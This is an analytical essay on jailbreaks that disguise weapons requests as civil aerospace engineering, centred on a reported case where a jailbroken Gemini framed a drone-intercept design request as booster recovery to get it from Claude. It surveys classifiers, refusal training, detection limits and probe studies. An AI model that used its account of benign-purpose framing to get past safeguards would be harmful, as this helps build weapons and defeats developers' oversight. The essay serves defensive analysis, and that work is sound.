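# Weapons requests disguised as civil aerospace engineering: how they get past AI safeguards, and what blocking them costs

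## What the disguise is and which safeguards it targets

Developers train large language models to refuse some kinds of help, including help with weapons engineering, and usually add software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. A disguised request seeks the refused help by presenting it as a harmless task that needs much the same technical answer. Aerospace suits this kind of disguise because civil and military vehicles share a lot of engineering. Much of what they share is guidance, navigation and control (GNC), the software that works out where a vehicle is, where it should go and how to steer it there.

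The usual example comes from a February 2026 post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The user inanna_malick described using a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The user told Gemini to obtain a design for an autonomous drone that could find, intercept and destroy a moving target. According to the post, Gemini succeeded by presenting the job as booster recovery, in which a drone catches a falling rocket booster in mid-air. The user concluded that a capable enough model can carry out such attacks in a way that may be hard to stop without breaking legitimate technical uses.

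This is one person's report, and no independent check of it has come to light. The post drew a single reply, which disputed that the two engineering problems are the same. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) reports that security researchers in Korea got past Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards in five minutes. That makes the attacking half of the set-up believable, but it isn't evidence of what Opus 4.6 then produced. The general lesson matters more, and it doesn't depend on the episode having gone exactly as told.

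### Jailbreaks, and two ways to disguise a request

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, defines a jailbreak as inducing a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour, so that it produces output its makers meant it to withhold. This definition covers tampering with the model itself as well as clever wording. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak more narrowly, as extra text placed around a forbidden question. A jailbreak is universal if the same text works on many questions, and non-universal if it works on only one or a few.

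The February case contains two jailbreaks. The post doesn't explain how Gemini lost its own safeguards. What Gemini then did to Opus fits MITRE's definition, but it doesn't quite fit the idea of a wrapping around a forbidden question, because the question itself has become a civil one. Such a disguise is also non-universal almost by nature, since a story about catching boosters is no use to someone who wants a nerve agent. Developers' test results often concern universal jailbreaks, so a defence can do very well on them and still let through a disguise made for a single task.

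*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, which helps to separate two techniques that people often lump together. In the first, which the paper calls benign context framing, the attacker changes the stated purpose of a harmful request by placing it in a setting that seems less risky. In the second, the attacker hides the words through misspellings, split-up words, unfamiliar scripts, codes, or languages that appear rarely in a model's training.

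Their experiment allows a rough comparison of the two. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked a seven-billion-parameter Italian-English model in 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families of techniques, at 9.4%. The family that includes benign context framing, role play and fiction reached 15.1%, while plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. Context framing was also the only technique used in at least one success on each of the nine tasks. I would not rely on the exact rates, because the target was far weaker than a frontier model and most conversations mixed several techniques.

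Newer evidence on hidden words supports the same conclusion. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on both models, covering 7,826 harmful aims. Fixed obfuscation almost never worked any more. Most successful attacks were adaptive, meaning they revised the prompt between attempts.

One weakness of hiding the words is that the result looks strange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that break a request into fragments and have the model reassemble them. The reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic's filters have already learned to block. Concealment also makes the model worse at the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that fragmented the request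 and obscured the answer.

Changing the stated purpose leaves no such traces. The request uses ordinary sentences and a working engineer's vocabulary, so the model has nothing to decode and can answer in plain language at full ability. Only the claim about who will use the answer and for what is false, and it reads exactly like a true one. The attacker's disadvantage comes later, because the answer solves the civil task but doesn't supply whatever else the weapon needs.

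### The safeguards a request meets

A request to a commercial model typically has to get past several systems, and CNAS considers this layering one of the main reasons jailbreaking has become harder since the early days of chatbots.

The input classifier comes first. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as prohibited. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is and is not allowed. The developer then picks the score at which the classifier blocks, partly by deciding how many innocent users to turn away. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The input classifier has only the prompt, so it must infer both whether the stated purpose is real and what the answer will contain.

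Giarrusso and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 could recognise a jailbreak attempt from the user's messages alone, using 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included the list of known techniques. The users were students with two hours each, who tried a wide range of tricks, many of them more conspicuous than a change of purpose.

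A classifier also covers only the subjects its constitution covers. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not drones. In September 2026, seven months after the Hacker News post, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) mentioned new classifiers to block misuse for surveillance and conventional weapons. So it is quite possible that no classifier built for its subject screened the disguised request in February, and that the model's own training was the main safeguard against it.

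The next safeguard is trained refusal, a model's learned tendency to decline requests it judges harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI long trained its models to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt implied. This works against openly malicious prompts but can fail when the user conceals their intent. The paper gives two prompts that ask for exactly the same technical information, one in slightly more suspicious wording. OpenAI's o3 model refused that one and answered the other completely.

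The trouble is worst for dual-use requests. Dual-use means useful for both civil and military or harmful purposes, and Yuan and colleagues apply the label to prompts that seem legitimate but could do harm if the answer goes into enough operational detail. Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, moves the judgement from the user's intent to the answer itself. During training each answer earns a reward

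r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. An answer that keeps to general guidance can still earn a good reward. The model no longer has to guess so much about what the user wants, but it now has to estimate what the answer would make possible in the wrong hands, and if it holds back the detail it holds it back from the honest engineer as well.

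Models are still inconsistent at this. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each of which poses the same underlying task in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. They also gave 20 models every dual-use prompt in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, a model answered all five safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%, while in 25% its safety depended on the wording. Weapons and physical harm was one of the two subject areas where models were most consistent across the three versions of a task, so the average probably overstates the problem for weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and it disagreed with human raters most on the dual-use ones.

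The same study examined why trained refusals fail. The researchers took dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed them to the model again and asked what sort of response would be appropriate. Some models classified a full answer as appropriate. Others, including GPT-5.4, more often recognised that the prompt called for limits, even though they had answered it without any. A good disguise presumably causes the first kind of failure, in which the model does not detect a need for caution.

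An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is written. It is the first safeguard to check what the user will actually receive, which helps a great deal when the content is dangerous in itself. Older output classifiers read only the answer, and attackers learned to defeat them by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt on arrival and then scores the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. When people were paid to break it, they found serious vulnerabilities at a rate per attempt 2.2 times lower than with separate input and output classifiers. A later version runs a check that takes little compute on the model's internal activations for all traffic, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic,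 compared with 0.38% for the first generation, and over 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

Those strong results concern a different weakness. Reading the prompt and answer together exposes coded language because the prompt contains the key. When a request disguises its purpose instead, the prompt contains a civil explanation and the answer matches it, so the extra context may even make the exchange look more innocent. An output classifier could ignore the explanation and judge the content by what it enables, but this makes much less sense for GNC software, which thousands of engineers have ordinary reasons to want, than for the synthesis of a nerve agent.

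These three safeguards are request-level filters, which judge only the current conversation. The last safeguard is account review, which developers carry out afterwards. Anthropic reports that its threat intelligence team has found people using its models for surveillance and for developing conventional weapons. A reviewer can compare many conversations and may notice inconsistencies in a user's civil story. By then the user already has the earlier answers, so the reviewer can only prevent further ones. The reviewer must also still infer purpose from what the user typed, though from a much longer record.

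### Why purpose is always an inference

Request-level filters have no access to a user's purpose, which is a fact about what that person will do after the conversation ends. Each filter's output in effect depends only on the conversation, so if a recovery engineer and a weapons builder send the same text, the filter gives the same result for both. More computing power or better training data does not change this, and neither does checking the model's internal activations, because those come from the same text. A filter can estimate how likely it is that someone who sends this text means harm and block the text if the estimate is too high, but this also blocks any honest engineer who sends it.

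Researchers who label prompts for safety tests face the same limit. Yuan and colleagues assigned intent from the prompt alone and acknowledge that the label can be rather subjective. In Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark, full help is the right response to the benign version of a task. But a perfectly disguised request would match the benign version word for word, so the benchmark would count full help to a user with harmful intent as a success.

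Real disguises are seldom perfect. Someone who needs more than the civil answer eventually has to ask for it, and those further questions give a filter evidence of the disguise. How much evidence they give depends on how much the civil and military tasks overlap.

There are four views on how to respond to these requests. The one behind the February post is that no filter on the request can separate the two uses without blocking legitimate work. Sceptics think the danger is overstated, because an answer about catching boosters is far from enough to build a working weapon. A more practical group accepts that filters miss some requests but still wants them, because an attacker needs more time and skill to get past each additional layer. Others would rather vet users than filter requests. They favour trusted access, which opens restricted capabilities only to users who have shown who they are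 and what they are working on.

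## What catching a booster shares with hitting a moving target

The February 2026 post claimed that gently meeting a falling booster and hitting a fleeing target involve identical physics. The reply argued that the two tasks differ almost from the first design decision. The reply is more convincing about complete systems, but the post is closer to the truth about the parts that go into them.

### Relative position and relative velocity

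To describe a meeting between two moving objects, engineers track the gap between them and how fast the gap is changing. Call the position of the approaching vehicle p and the position of the target q. The relative position r and the relative velocity v are then

r = q − p and v = dr/dt

The position of one object relative to the other, r, consists of three numbers, one for each direction in space. The objects meet at the time T when r(T) = 0, whether a helicopter is hooking a rocket stage or a missile is hitting an aircraft.

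The terminal condition is what must be true at the moment of meeting, and here the tasks differ:

- Recovery: r(T) = 0 and v(T) ≈ 0
- Strike: r(T) = 0, while v(T) can take any value

Recovering a booster requires getting six numbers right at once, while a strike requires only three, so recovery is harder when the target behaves the same way in both cases.

The word "identical" is accurate for the laws of motion, since Newton's equations govern r and v in both tasks. Those equations also govern a thrown ball and the Moon's orbit, so sharing them is little evidence that two engineering problems are the same. An engineering problem also includes its terminal condition, the vehicle's limits and the target's behaviour.

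The two conditions differ by a single term, but the tasks differ well before their last second, as two spacecraft sent to the same pair of asteroids show. NASA built the first, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), to crash. On 26 September 2022 it hit Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. *Bullseye! NASA’s DART Mission Impacts Asteroid Target in World First*, from Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that ran the mission, gives the speed as roughly 22,530 kilometres per hour.

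The second spacecraft, Hera, belongs to the European Space Agency (ESA) and left Earth in October 2024 to inspect the damage. It had to slow down first, which ESA (2026) described as the mission's most challenging activity since lift-off. Under the plan in ESA's *Finding Hera’s way* (2026), Hera would fire its thrusters for 93 minutes on 15 October 2026 to nearly match the asteroids' velocity, then make a shorter correction a week later. Hera has since arrived and is moving about 50,000 times more slowly than DART was on arrival. According to El Español's *La sonda de DART provocó un cráter* (2026), its average speed is 12 centimetres per second, and it is 25 to 30 kilometres from the two bodies.

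Hera keeps its distance, so it satisfies only the velocity condition. Two small satellites it carries should eventually satisfy both conditions by landing on Dimorphos in the final phase, according to the mission plans described in Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). The same article mentions that Hera has two identical cameras in case one fails. DART's only instrument was a single camera. Hera's team will spend six months studying the asteroids, whereas DART only had to keep working until it hit one.

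The velocity condition therefore affects a vehicle's fuel, schedule and equipment long before the meeting. A designer can't leave the choice between a soft and a hard ending until last, which was one of the main points in the reply to the post.

### Where the two tasks part

The reply's best argument is that a falling booster is more predictable than an aircraft trying to escape. How r changes depends on the acceleration of both objects. Gravity and air resistance account for most of a falling booster's acceleration, so a recovery team can predict its path fairly well and plan in advance where to meet it. A pilot trying to escape chooses how to accelerate, partly in response to the pursuer, so a plan made for a predictable fall doesn't account for the aircraft's turns. Engineers call this kind of chase a pursuit–evasion problem, in which each side's best move depends on what the other does.

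Real catches make this argument stronger than the reply did, because boosters orient and slow themselves in ways that make the catch easier. On 2 May 2022 (3 May at its New Zealand launch site), the launch company Rocket Lab made the closest real attempt at what the post describes. According to Rocket Lab (2022), the first stage of its Electron rocket turned itself to a suitable angle for re-entry, then opened a small parachute to steady its fall and a large one to slow it. At 6,500 feet (about 2,000 metres), a helicopter met the stage and caught the parachute line with a hook on a long cable.

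A booster also sends flight data, called telemetry, by radio. Rocket Lab planned a second catch in November 2022 but briefly lost the stage's telemetry during re-entry. The company's *Catch Me If You Can* (2022) explains that standard safety procedure then required the helicopter to leave the capture zone, and the stage came down in the sea. A hostile target sends no such data, and it doesn't open a parachute that would make it easier to reach.

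SpaceX's catches are even less like a chase. The Super Heavy booster of its Starship rocket flies back to the launch tower, which closes two mechanical arms around it. SpaceX first succeeded on 13 October 2024. Smithsonian Magazine's *SpaceX Launches Starship Mega Rocket and Catches Its Booster in Midair* reports that the 233-foot (71-metre) booster relit three engines to slow its descent and was caught about seven minutes after launch. Because the tower is fixed, the relative velocity between the two is the booster's velocity over the ground. The booster does all the manoeuvring, towards a place its operators chose and surveyed.

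The reply also covered what happens during and after contact. A recovery vehicle has to limit the jolt, stay under control with the added weight and survive. Rocket Lab's first catch ended because of this problem. The helicopter pilot noticed that the load behaved differently from the test loads and released the stage within moments. SpaceNews quoted Peter Beck, the company's chief executive, as saying that the crew "just didn't like the way the load was feeling beneath the helicopter". The helicopter had already met the stage successfully, so someone who only wanted to hit it would have had no further problem to solve.

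Engineers catching a booster also need a safe way to abort. Before its first attempt, SpaceX set thousands of criteria for the booster and the tower. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to attempt first booster catch during the Starship Flight 5 mission* quotes the company as saying that the catch required healthy systems on both and a manual command from the flight director, and that automated health checks could also call it off.

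Those precautions mattered in November 2026, when SpaceX first tried to recover both stages of a Starship. A low-fuel alarm cut short the booster's burn back towards the launch site, leaving it out of position. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*, the guidance system then automatically abandoned the catch and sent the booster out over the Gulf. Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026) reports that it exploded before reaching the water. The tower was unharmed and caught the upper stage the next day. If the booster had continued its approach and damaged the arms, the tower might not have been able to catch the upper stage.

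A strike needs stability and some fault tolerance too, because a vehicle that tumbles or breaks down on the way misses its target. DART, for example, flew for ten months and had one chance to hit. The reply therefore overstated its case when it described these two properties as close to the opposite of what a weapon requires, though it was right about gentle contact and control after contact. Catching and striking do differ in the right response to a fault. A recovery team breaks off to protect the crew or the tower, while a vehicle built to strike is lost even if everything goes well.

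The argument from evasion is also weaker for some targets than others, because many moving objects don't react to pursuit. Fortem Technologies, an American company that sells drones for catching other drones, claims that only 15% of target drones evade its first shot. The company doesn't say how it counted, or whether those drones dodged or the shot missed. The figure also doesn't cover fast aircraft with a pilot on board, which are closer to the kind of target the reply was about.

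### What the two tasks still share

The two kinds of project end differently and have different targets, but they share a lot of work. Both need sensors to measure where the other object is, and state estimation to turn those imperfect measurements into a best estimate of position and velocity. Both also need flight control to keep the vehicle steady and on its intended path. Engineers test all of this in simulation before risking hardware.

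According to ESA, its Flight Dynamics team navigates a spacecraft by first determining its position and orbit as precisely as possible, then working out the instructions that will move it to where it needs to be next. This description would fit equally well if the spacecraft were meant to crash. For the Hera mission, ESA assigned more than 50 mathematicians, physicists and engineers to this work, with around ten on each shift.

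DART, which was built to hit an asteroid, shows the same overlap. Its camera and GNC system steered it through the last 90,000 kilometres. Hera needed the same categories of software to rendezvous with that asteroid. It also navigates partly by camera, and its onboard GNC system processes the data and carries out manoeuvres by itself because radio signals take too long to reach it for anyone to steer it live.

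DART's software also had to tell the two asteroids apart and aim for the smaller one. Booster recovery has no real equivalent, since there is only one booster and it transmits its position. A planetary defence mission therefore needed to pick one object out of several for purely civil reasons, though this may sound like the most military part of the February request.

Extreme accuracy is just as ambiguous, because very strict position requirements are normal in civil rocketry. Four days before the first tower catch, SpaceX's Bill Gerstenmaier told a National Academies committee that an earlier booster had come down in the ocean with half-centimetre accuracy, and gave this as the reason to think a return to the tower could work.

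Catching a booster and hitting a moving target also share some simulation work. After the helicopter released the stage, Beck said Rocket Lab would probably update its simulator to reproduce the real load and then run more tests. A weapons developer would also want to correct a simulator against flight data. That developer would need a model of how a target evades rather than one of a load swinging under a helicopter, but either project could use the models of the air, the sensors and the vehicle's own motion.

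This overlap is greatest for general requests. An explanation of how to combine two noisy position measurements is the same for everyone who asks. An answer about a particular vehicle depends on its mass, engines and sensors, so less of it carries over to other vehicles. Hera's flight software would not have worked on DART, although the two teams could have learned from many of the same textbooks.

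### Why the ending does not reveal the purpose

Public examples show that terminal conditions are an unreliable test of purpose, even though they differ between the two problems. A filter that allowed requests in which two vehicles meet gently and blocked those in which they collide would allow some weapons work and block some civil work.

DART would fail the test, although nobody doubts that it was civil. It had to hit Dimorphos at high speed to change the moonlet's orbit. The team expected the orbital period to shorten by roughly 10 minutes, and telescopes later measured a reduction of 33 minutes. The language used to describe the mission would fare no better with a filter. The laboratory put "Bullseye!" in its headline, and an official quoted by NASA was pleased that the agency had shown it could aim a spacecraft precisely enough to hit a small body in space.

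Fortem's DroneHunter would pass, or nearly pass, although it is a defence product. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* describes a 2021 test in the Utah desert in which DroneHunter, steered by software, followed another drone by radar and fired a net over it. A parachute attached to the net lowered the captured drone to the ground. A person had authorised the hunt, and the company's chief technology officer told Undark that every customer wants a human involved. Forces in Ukraine already use the system.

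This case doesn't fit either terminal condition neatly. The net covers the last part of the distance, so the two aircraft don't need to match speeds, yet the target comes down softly and often intact. Fortem claims more than 4,500 captures and says the DroneHunter can tow smaller drones to a safe place, but it also calls the product a weapon on its own page.

Buyers value the soft ending because it lowers the risk to civilians. Roaten reports in *New C-UAS task force makes first acquisition* that an American counter-drone task force bought two DroneHunters, which the Defense Department considers ideal inside the United States, where that risk has to be as low as possible. Fortem also obtained a status under the Export Administration Regulations, the American export rules that cover dual-use goods, which let it sell the system and related technology abroad without a licence. So even government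 officials who could examine the finished product placed it under dual-use rules.

Debris removal lies somewhere between catching a booster and intercepting a hostile drone. A spacecraft sent to grab a dead satellite would have to approach slowly, since a hard collision would create more debris. The satellite would not evade the spacecraft or assist the capture, and it might send no signal. The work is at an early stage. The Electron that launched on the day of the helicopter catch carried AuroraSat-1, a satellite built by Aurora Propulsion Technologies to test debris removal technologies. An engineer in this field could have a good civil reason to ask how to approach an object that doesn't cooperate, which removes one of the clearer differences between recovery and pursuit.

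Undark cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which gives the usual definition of autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. That definition doesn't mention speed at contact either. Whether a project meets it depends on what the project selects, what it does to the target and who gives the order, and r and v don't include any of that information.

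### The part of the claim that survives

The two problems are not identical. A genuine design for catching a booster relies on a target that follows a predictable path and reports its position. Much of the design deals with slowing down, surviving the contact and deciding when to abort. Someone who obtained it to attack an evading aircraft would still have a lot of work to do, and some of the design would be useless to them.

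Catching a booster and hitting a moving target involve many of the same individual requests, and the civil version of these requests is both accurate and innocent. A user who wants to estimate an object's path from noisy data doesn't even need the booster story, because students and engineers in many fields routinely ask how to do this.

The story may be the more suspicious part. Rocket Lab used a crewed helicopter and SpaceX uses a tower, so a drone that catches boosters would be new. By February 2023, Rocket Lab was considering giving up mid-air catches and refurbishing stages recovered from the sea instead, according to SpaceNews. Very few people can have an honest need for a complete design for such a drone. A filter therefore has much more evidence of misuse when a user asks for the complete system than when the user asks for one component at a time.

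## The view that no filter on the request can separate the two uses

The user behind the February post generalized from one success, which is weak evidence for a claim about every possible filter. One can make a much better argument with statistics, by granting that a filter can catch disguised requests, even most of them, and then calculating how many honest engineers it has to turn away to do so.

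### How overlap limits a filter

Two rates describe how well a filter works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of disguised requests it blocks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate requests it blocks. Blocking everything makes both rates 100% and blocking nothing makes both 0%, so a useful filter needs a TPR well above its FPR.

How wide the gap can be depends on how different the two groups of requests are. Write P for the distribution of legitimate requests, meaning how often honest users send each possible text, and Q for the distribution of disguised ones. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart P and Q are. Take any set of texts A, and compare the share of disguised requests that fall in A with the share of legitimate requests that do. The distance is the largest difference that any choice of A can give:

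TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if both groups send every text equally often, and 1 if they never send the same text.

The texts that a filter blocks form one such set. For that set, Q(A) is the true-positive rate and P(A) is the false-positive rate, so their difference can't exceed the distance:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is a standard result. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, notes that it applies to any detector whose alarm depends only on the evidence it receives. It also covers filters that decide partly by chance, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows for software that tries to spot AI-written essays. Letting a filter read the model's answer may help a mediocre filter get closer to the limit, but it doesn't raise the limit, because the model writes the answer from the same request.

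Suppose the distance is 0.2. A filter that catches 90% of disguised requests must then block at least 70% of legitimate ones. If the developer will only block 1% of legitimate requests, the filter catches at most 21% of the disguised ones. Other distances give these limits:

| Distance | Legitimate requests blocked if the filter catches 90% of disguised ones | Disguised requests caught if the filter blocks 1% of legitimate ones |
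| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | at least 90% | at most 1% |
| 0.2 | at least 70% | at most 21% |
| 0.5 | at least 40% | at most 51% |
| 0.9 | possibly none | at most 91% |

A filter may have to block more legitimate requests than the table suggests. Suppose people send only three texts. Honest engineers send them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and attackers send them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, so the distance is 0.2. A filter that blocks only the third text catches 40% of disguised requests and blocks 20% of legitimate ones, and this 20-point gap is the largest the bound allows. To catch 90%, the filter must also block the second text and two-thirds of the requests that use the first. It then blocks about 83% of legitimate requests, well above the minimum of 70%.

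This is the best any filter could do with those three texts, because it starts with the text most typical of attackers and works down. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes the same kind of ideal detector, which compares how likely a text is under each distribution. Real filters have to estimate those likelihoods, so they do worse.

### Who gets blocked

An average over all legitimate users can hide most of the cost, because the blocks fall mainly on people whose work resembles the disguise. Garland's version of the bound covers a subgroup G of honest users:

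FPR for G ≥ TPR − TV(G, Q)

Suppose G is the engineers who work on rendezvous, capture and debris removal, and their requests are only 0.05 away from disguised ones. A filter that catches 80% of disguised requests must then block at least 75% of theirs. If they send one in every thousand legitimate requests, blocking 75% of them adds only 0.075 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. A filter could stay within the 0.1% false-positive rate that Anthropic's researchers allowed in one comparison and still refuse three-quarters of the requests from the engineers it affects most.

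These numbers are invented, but detectors of AI-written text show the same pattern. Garland cites tests in which seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. Better engineering might have reduced that figure, since the detectors were not necessarily close to the theoretical limit. But Garland argues that it can't eliminate false flags for writers whose essays overlap with AI output.

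A developer could instead promise that no honest engineer will face more than a 1% chance of being blocked. If the honest engineer whose requests most resemble the disguised ones has requests at a distance of 0.05 from them, the filter can catch at most 6% of disguised requests.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Hostile requests are rare, which causes a separate problem even for a filter that distinguishes the two groups well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer receives 1,000,000 aerospace requests, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would flag 90 hostile requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Staff who reviewed every flagged request would read about 112 for each hostile one they found.

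The share of flags that are right is called precision. If π is the share of requests that are hostile, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In this example π is 0.0001, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be right, the filter could block only about one legitimate request in 11,000. The filter is already very good, because its rates are possible only with a distance of at least 0.89.

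Precision is low even when attacks are more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful behaviour by language models, assumes that about 8% of real queries are malicious, 800 times the share in the example. In its illustration, only 44% of flagged queries are malicious.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the effect on a related task, detecting AI agents that have started following an attacker's planted instructions. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, one detector that looked good on standard measures raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all designed to resemble attacks. The sessions designed to resemble attacks are the closer comparison for aerospace engineers,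 though the sessions were synthetic and the detector was built to detect hijacking rather than a false purpose.

The same paper explains why published scores can look more favorable. In the eleven audited evaluations that mixed both kinds of session, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

A filter with low precision may still be worth having. The one in the invented example wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate requests, and developers report lower rates than that on general traffic. But when precision is low, a flag is not good evidence that a particular user is building a weapon.

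### Why a good disguise shrinks the distance

The attacker partly controls the distance between the two groups. Someone who studies how engineers write can send requests that engineers often send, which moves Q towards P. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) likewise argues that an attacker can evade detectors of AI-written text by using a language model to imitate human writing more closely. In the February case, too, a language model reportedly wrote the disguise. A capable model has been trained on a great deal of engineering prose, so it should be good at writing ordinary engineering questions.

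Nothing an honest engineer writes in a request can prove good intentions, because an attacker can copy the same wording. Developers who want to detect AI-written text have an option that the engineer lacks. They can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output that makes it easier to distinguish from human writing.

The variety of legitimate users also helps the attacker. Garland distinguishes two reasons why detection is hard. Attackers may get better at imitating honest users, or honest users may be so varied that some already write like the imitations. The second problem exists even if attackers never improve. Civil aerospace includes students, hobbyists, planetary defence teams and companies that catch drones in nets, so an unusual request may well resemble one that an honest user has already made.

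A disguised request can also get past a filter without becoming more like an honest one. Paraphrase tests by Uppaal and colleagues suggest that rewording a request without changing its meaning is sometimes enough.

### Training on known disguises

A developer could train a filter to recognise known disguises. This works against those disguises and similar ones, but recent experiments give several reasons to doubt that it works against new kinds.

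Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested how well a jailbreak detector generalizes. They combined 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests to build a dataset of 10,800 attempts, and ran these on five open-weight models, each with roughly three to eight billion publicly available parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Each probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

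When the training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Half the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was often worse than guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. Accuracy on omitted methods was consistently higher for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

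Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, though they acknowledge that their probes may have been too simple to find a common feature. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether the user had hostile intent, which is what a filter for disguised requests would need to detect. The researchers also tested the probes on attack methods left out of training, while a new civil cover story may use the same method as an old one. A filter trained on several cover stories might therefore carry over better to a new one than these probes did to new methods, but the study gives no direct evidence either way.

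*False Sense of Security* (2025) addresses intent more directly, because it tested probes trained to recognise malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on the kinds of data they were trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other kinds. The paper attributes the drop to the probes learning superficial patterns in the training data.

Abbasi and colleagues found an example of such a pattern. One of their detectors, which weighed the words in each session's record, separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly on one benchmark. Its strongest sign of harmlessness was the token "2026", which appeared in 74.2% of the harmless training sessions but only 4.6% of the attacked ones because of how the benchmark's creators had generated the data. None of the detectors trained on that benchmark did better than chance on a second one.

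A monitor trained on neither benchmark still performed well on the second, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It used a general-purpose language model to judge whether an agent's latest action served a goal the user hadn't set. This suggests that a filter that reasons about a request could avoid some of the failures of one that matches it to past examples. But the monitor could compare the agent's actions with the user's instructions, whereas a filter looking for a false purpose has no independent record to check.

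### Vassilev's proof

A different argument comes from mathematical logic. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that attackers can defeat any finite set of guardrails. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. According to NIST, he compares the result to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

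Vassilev's 2025 manuscript treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Infinitely many prompts break the rules, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
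3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. Writing n inside that program takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. The program would therefore output a prompt that, according to the statement just verified, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

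The manuscript concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts. A second theorem applies similar reasoning to real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test them all.

The step from the theorem to the conclusion is the weak point. The theorem concerns an unprovable statement about program length, but a filter can block a prompt without proving anything of that kind. It could block every prompt. To show that attackers can always defeat a useful filter, the proof would also need to assume that the filter lets legitimate prompts pass, and then connect the unprovable statement to a mistake in sorting prompts. The manuscript asserts this connection but doesn't derive it.

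Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do require a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. They prove that for some language models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof hides harmful instructions inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. It relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, and they concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. The construction also resembles hidden wording more than a false purpose, because a slower filter could solve the puzzle and find the instructions.

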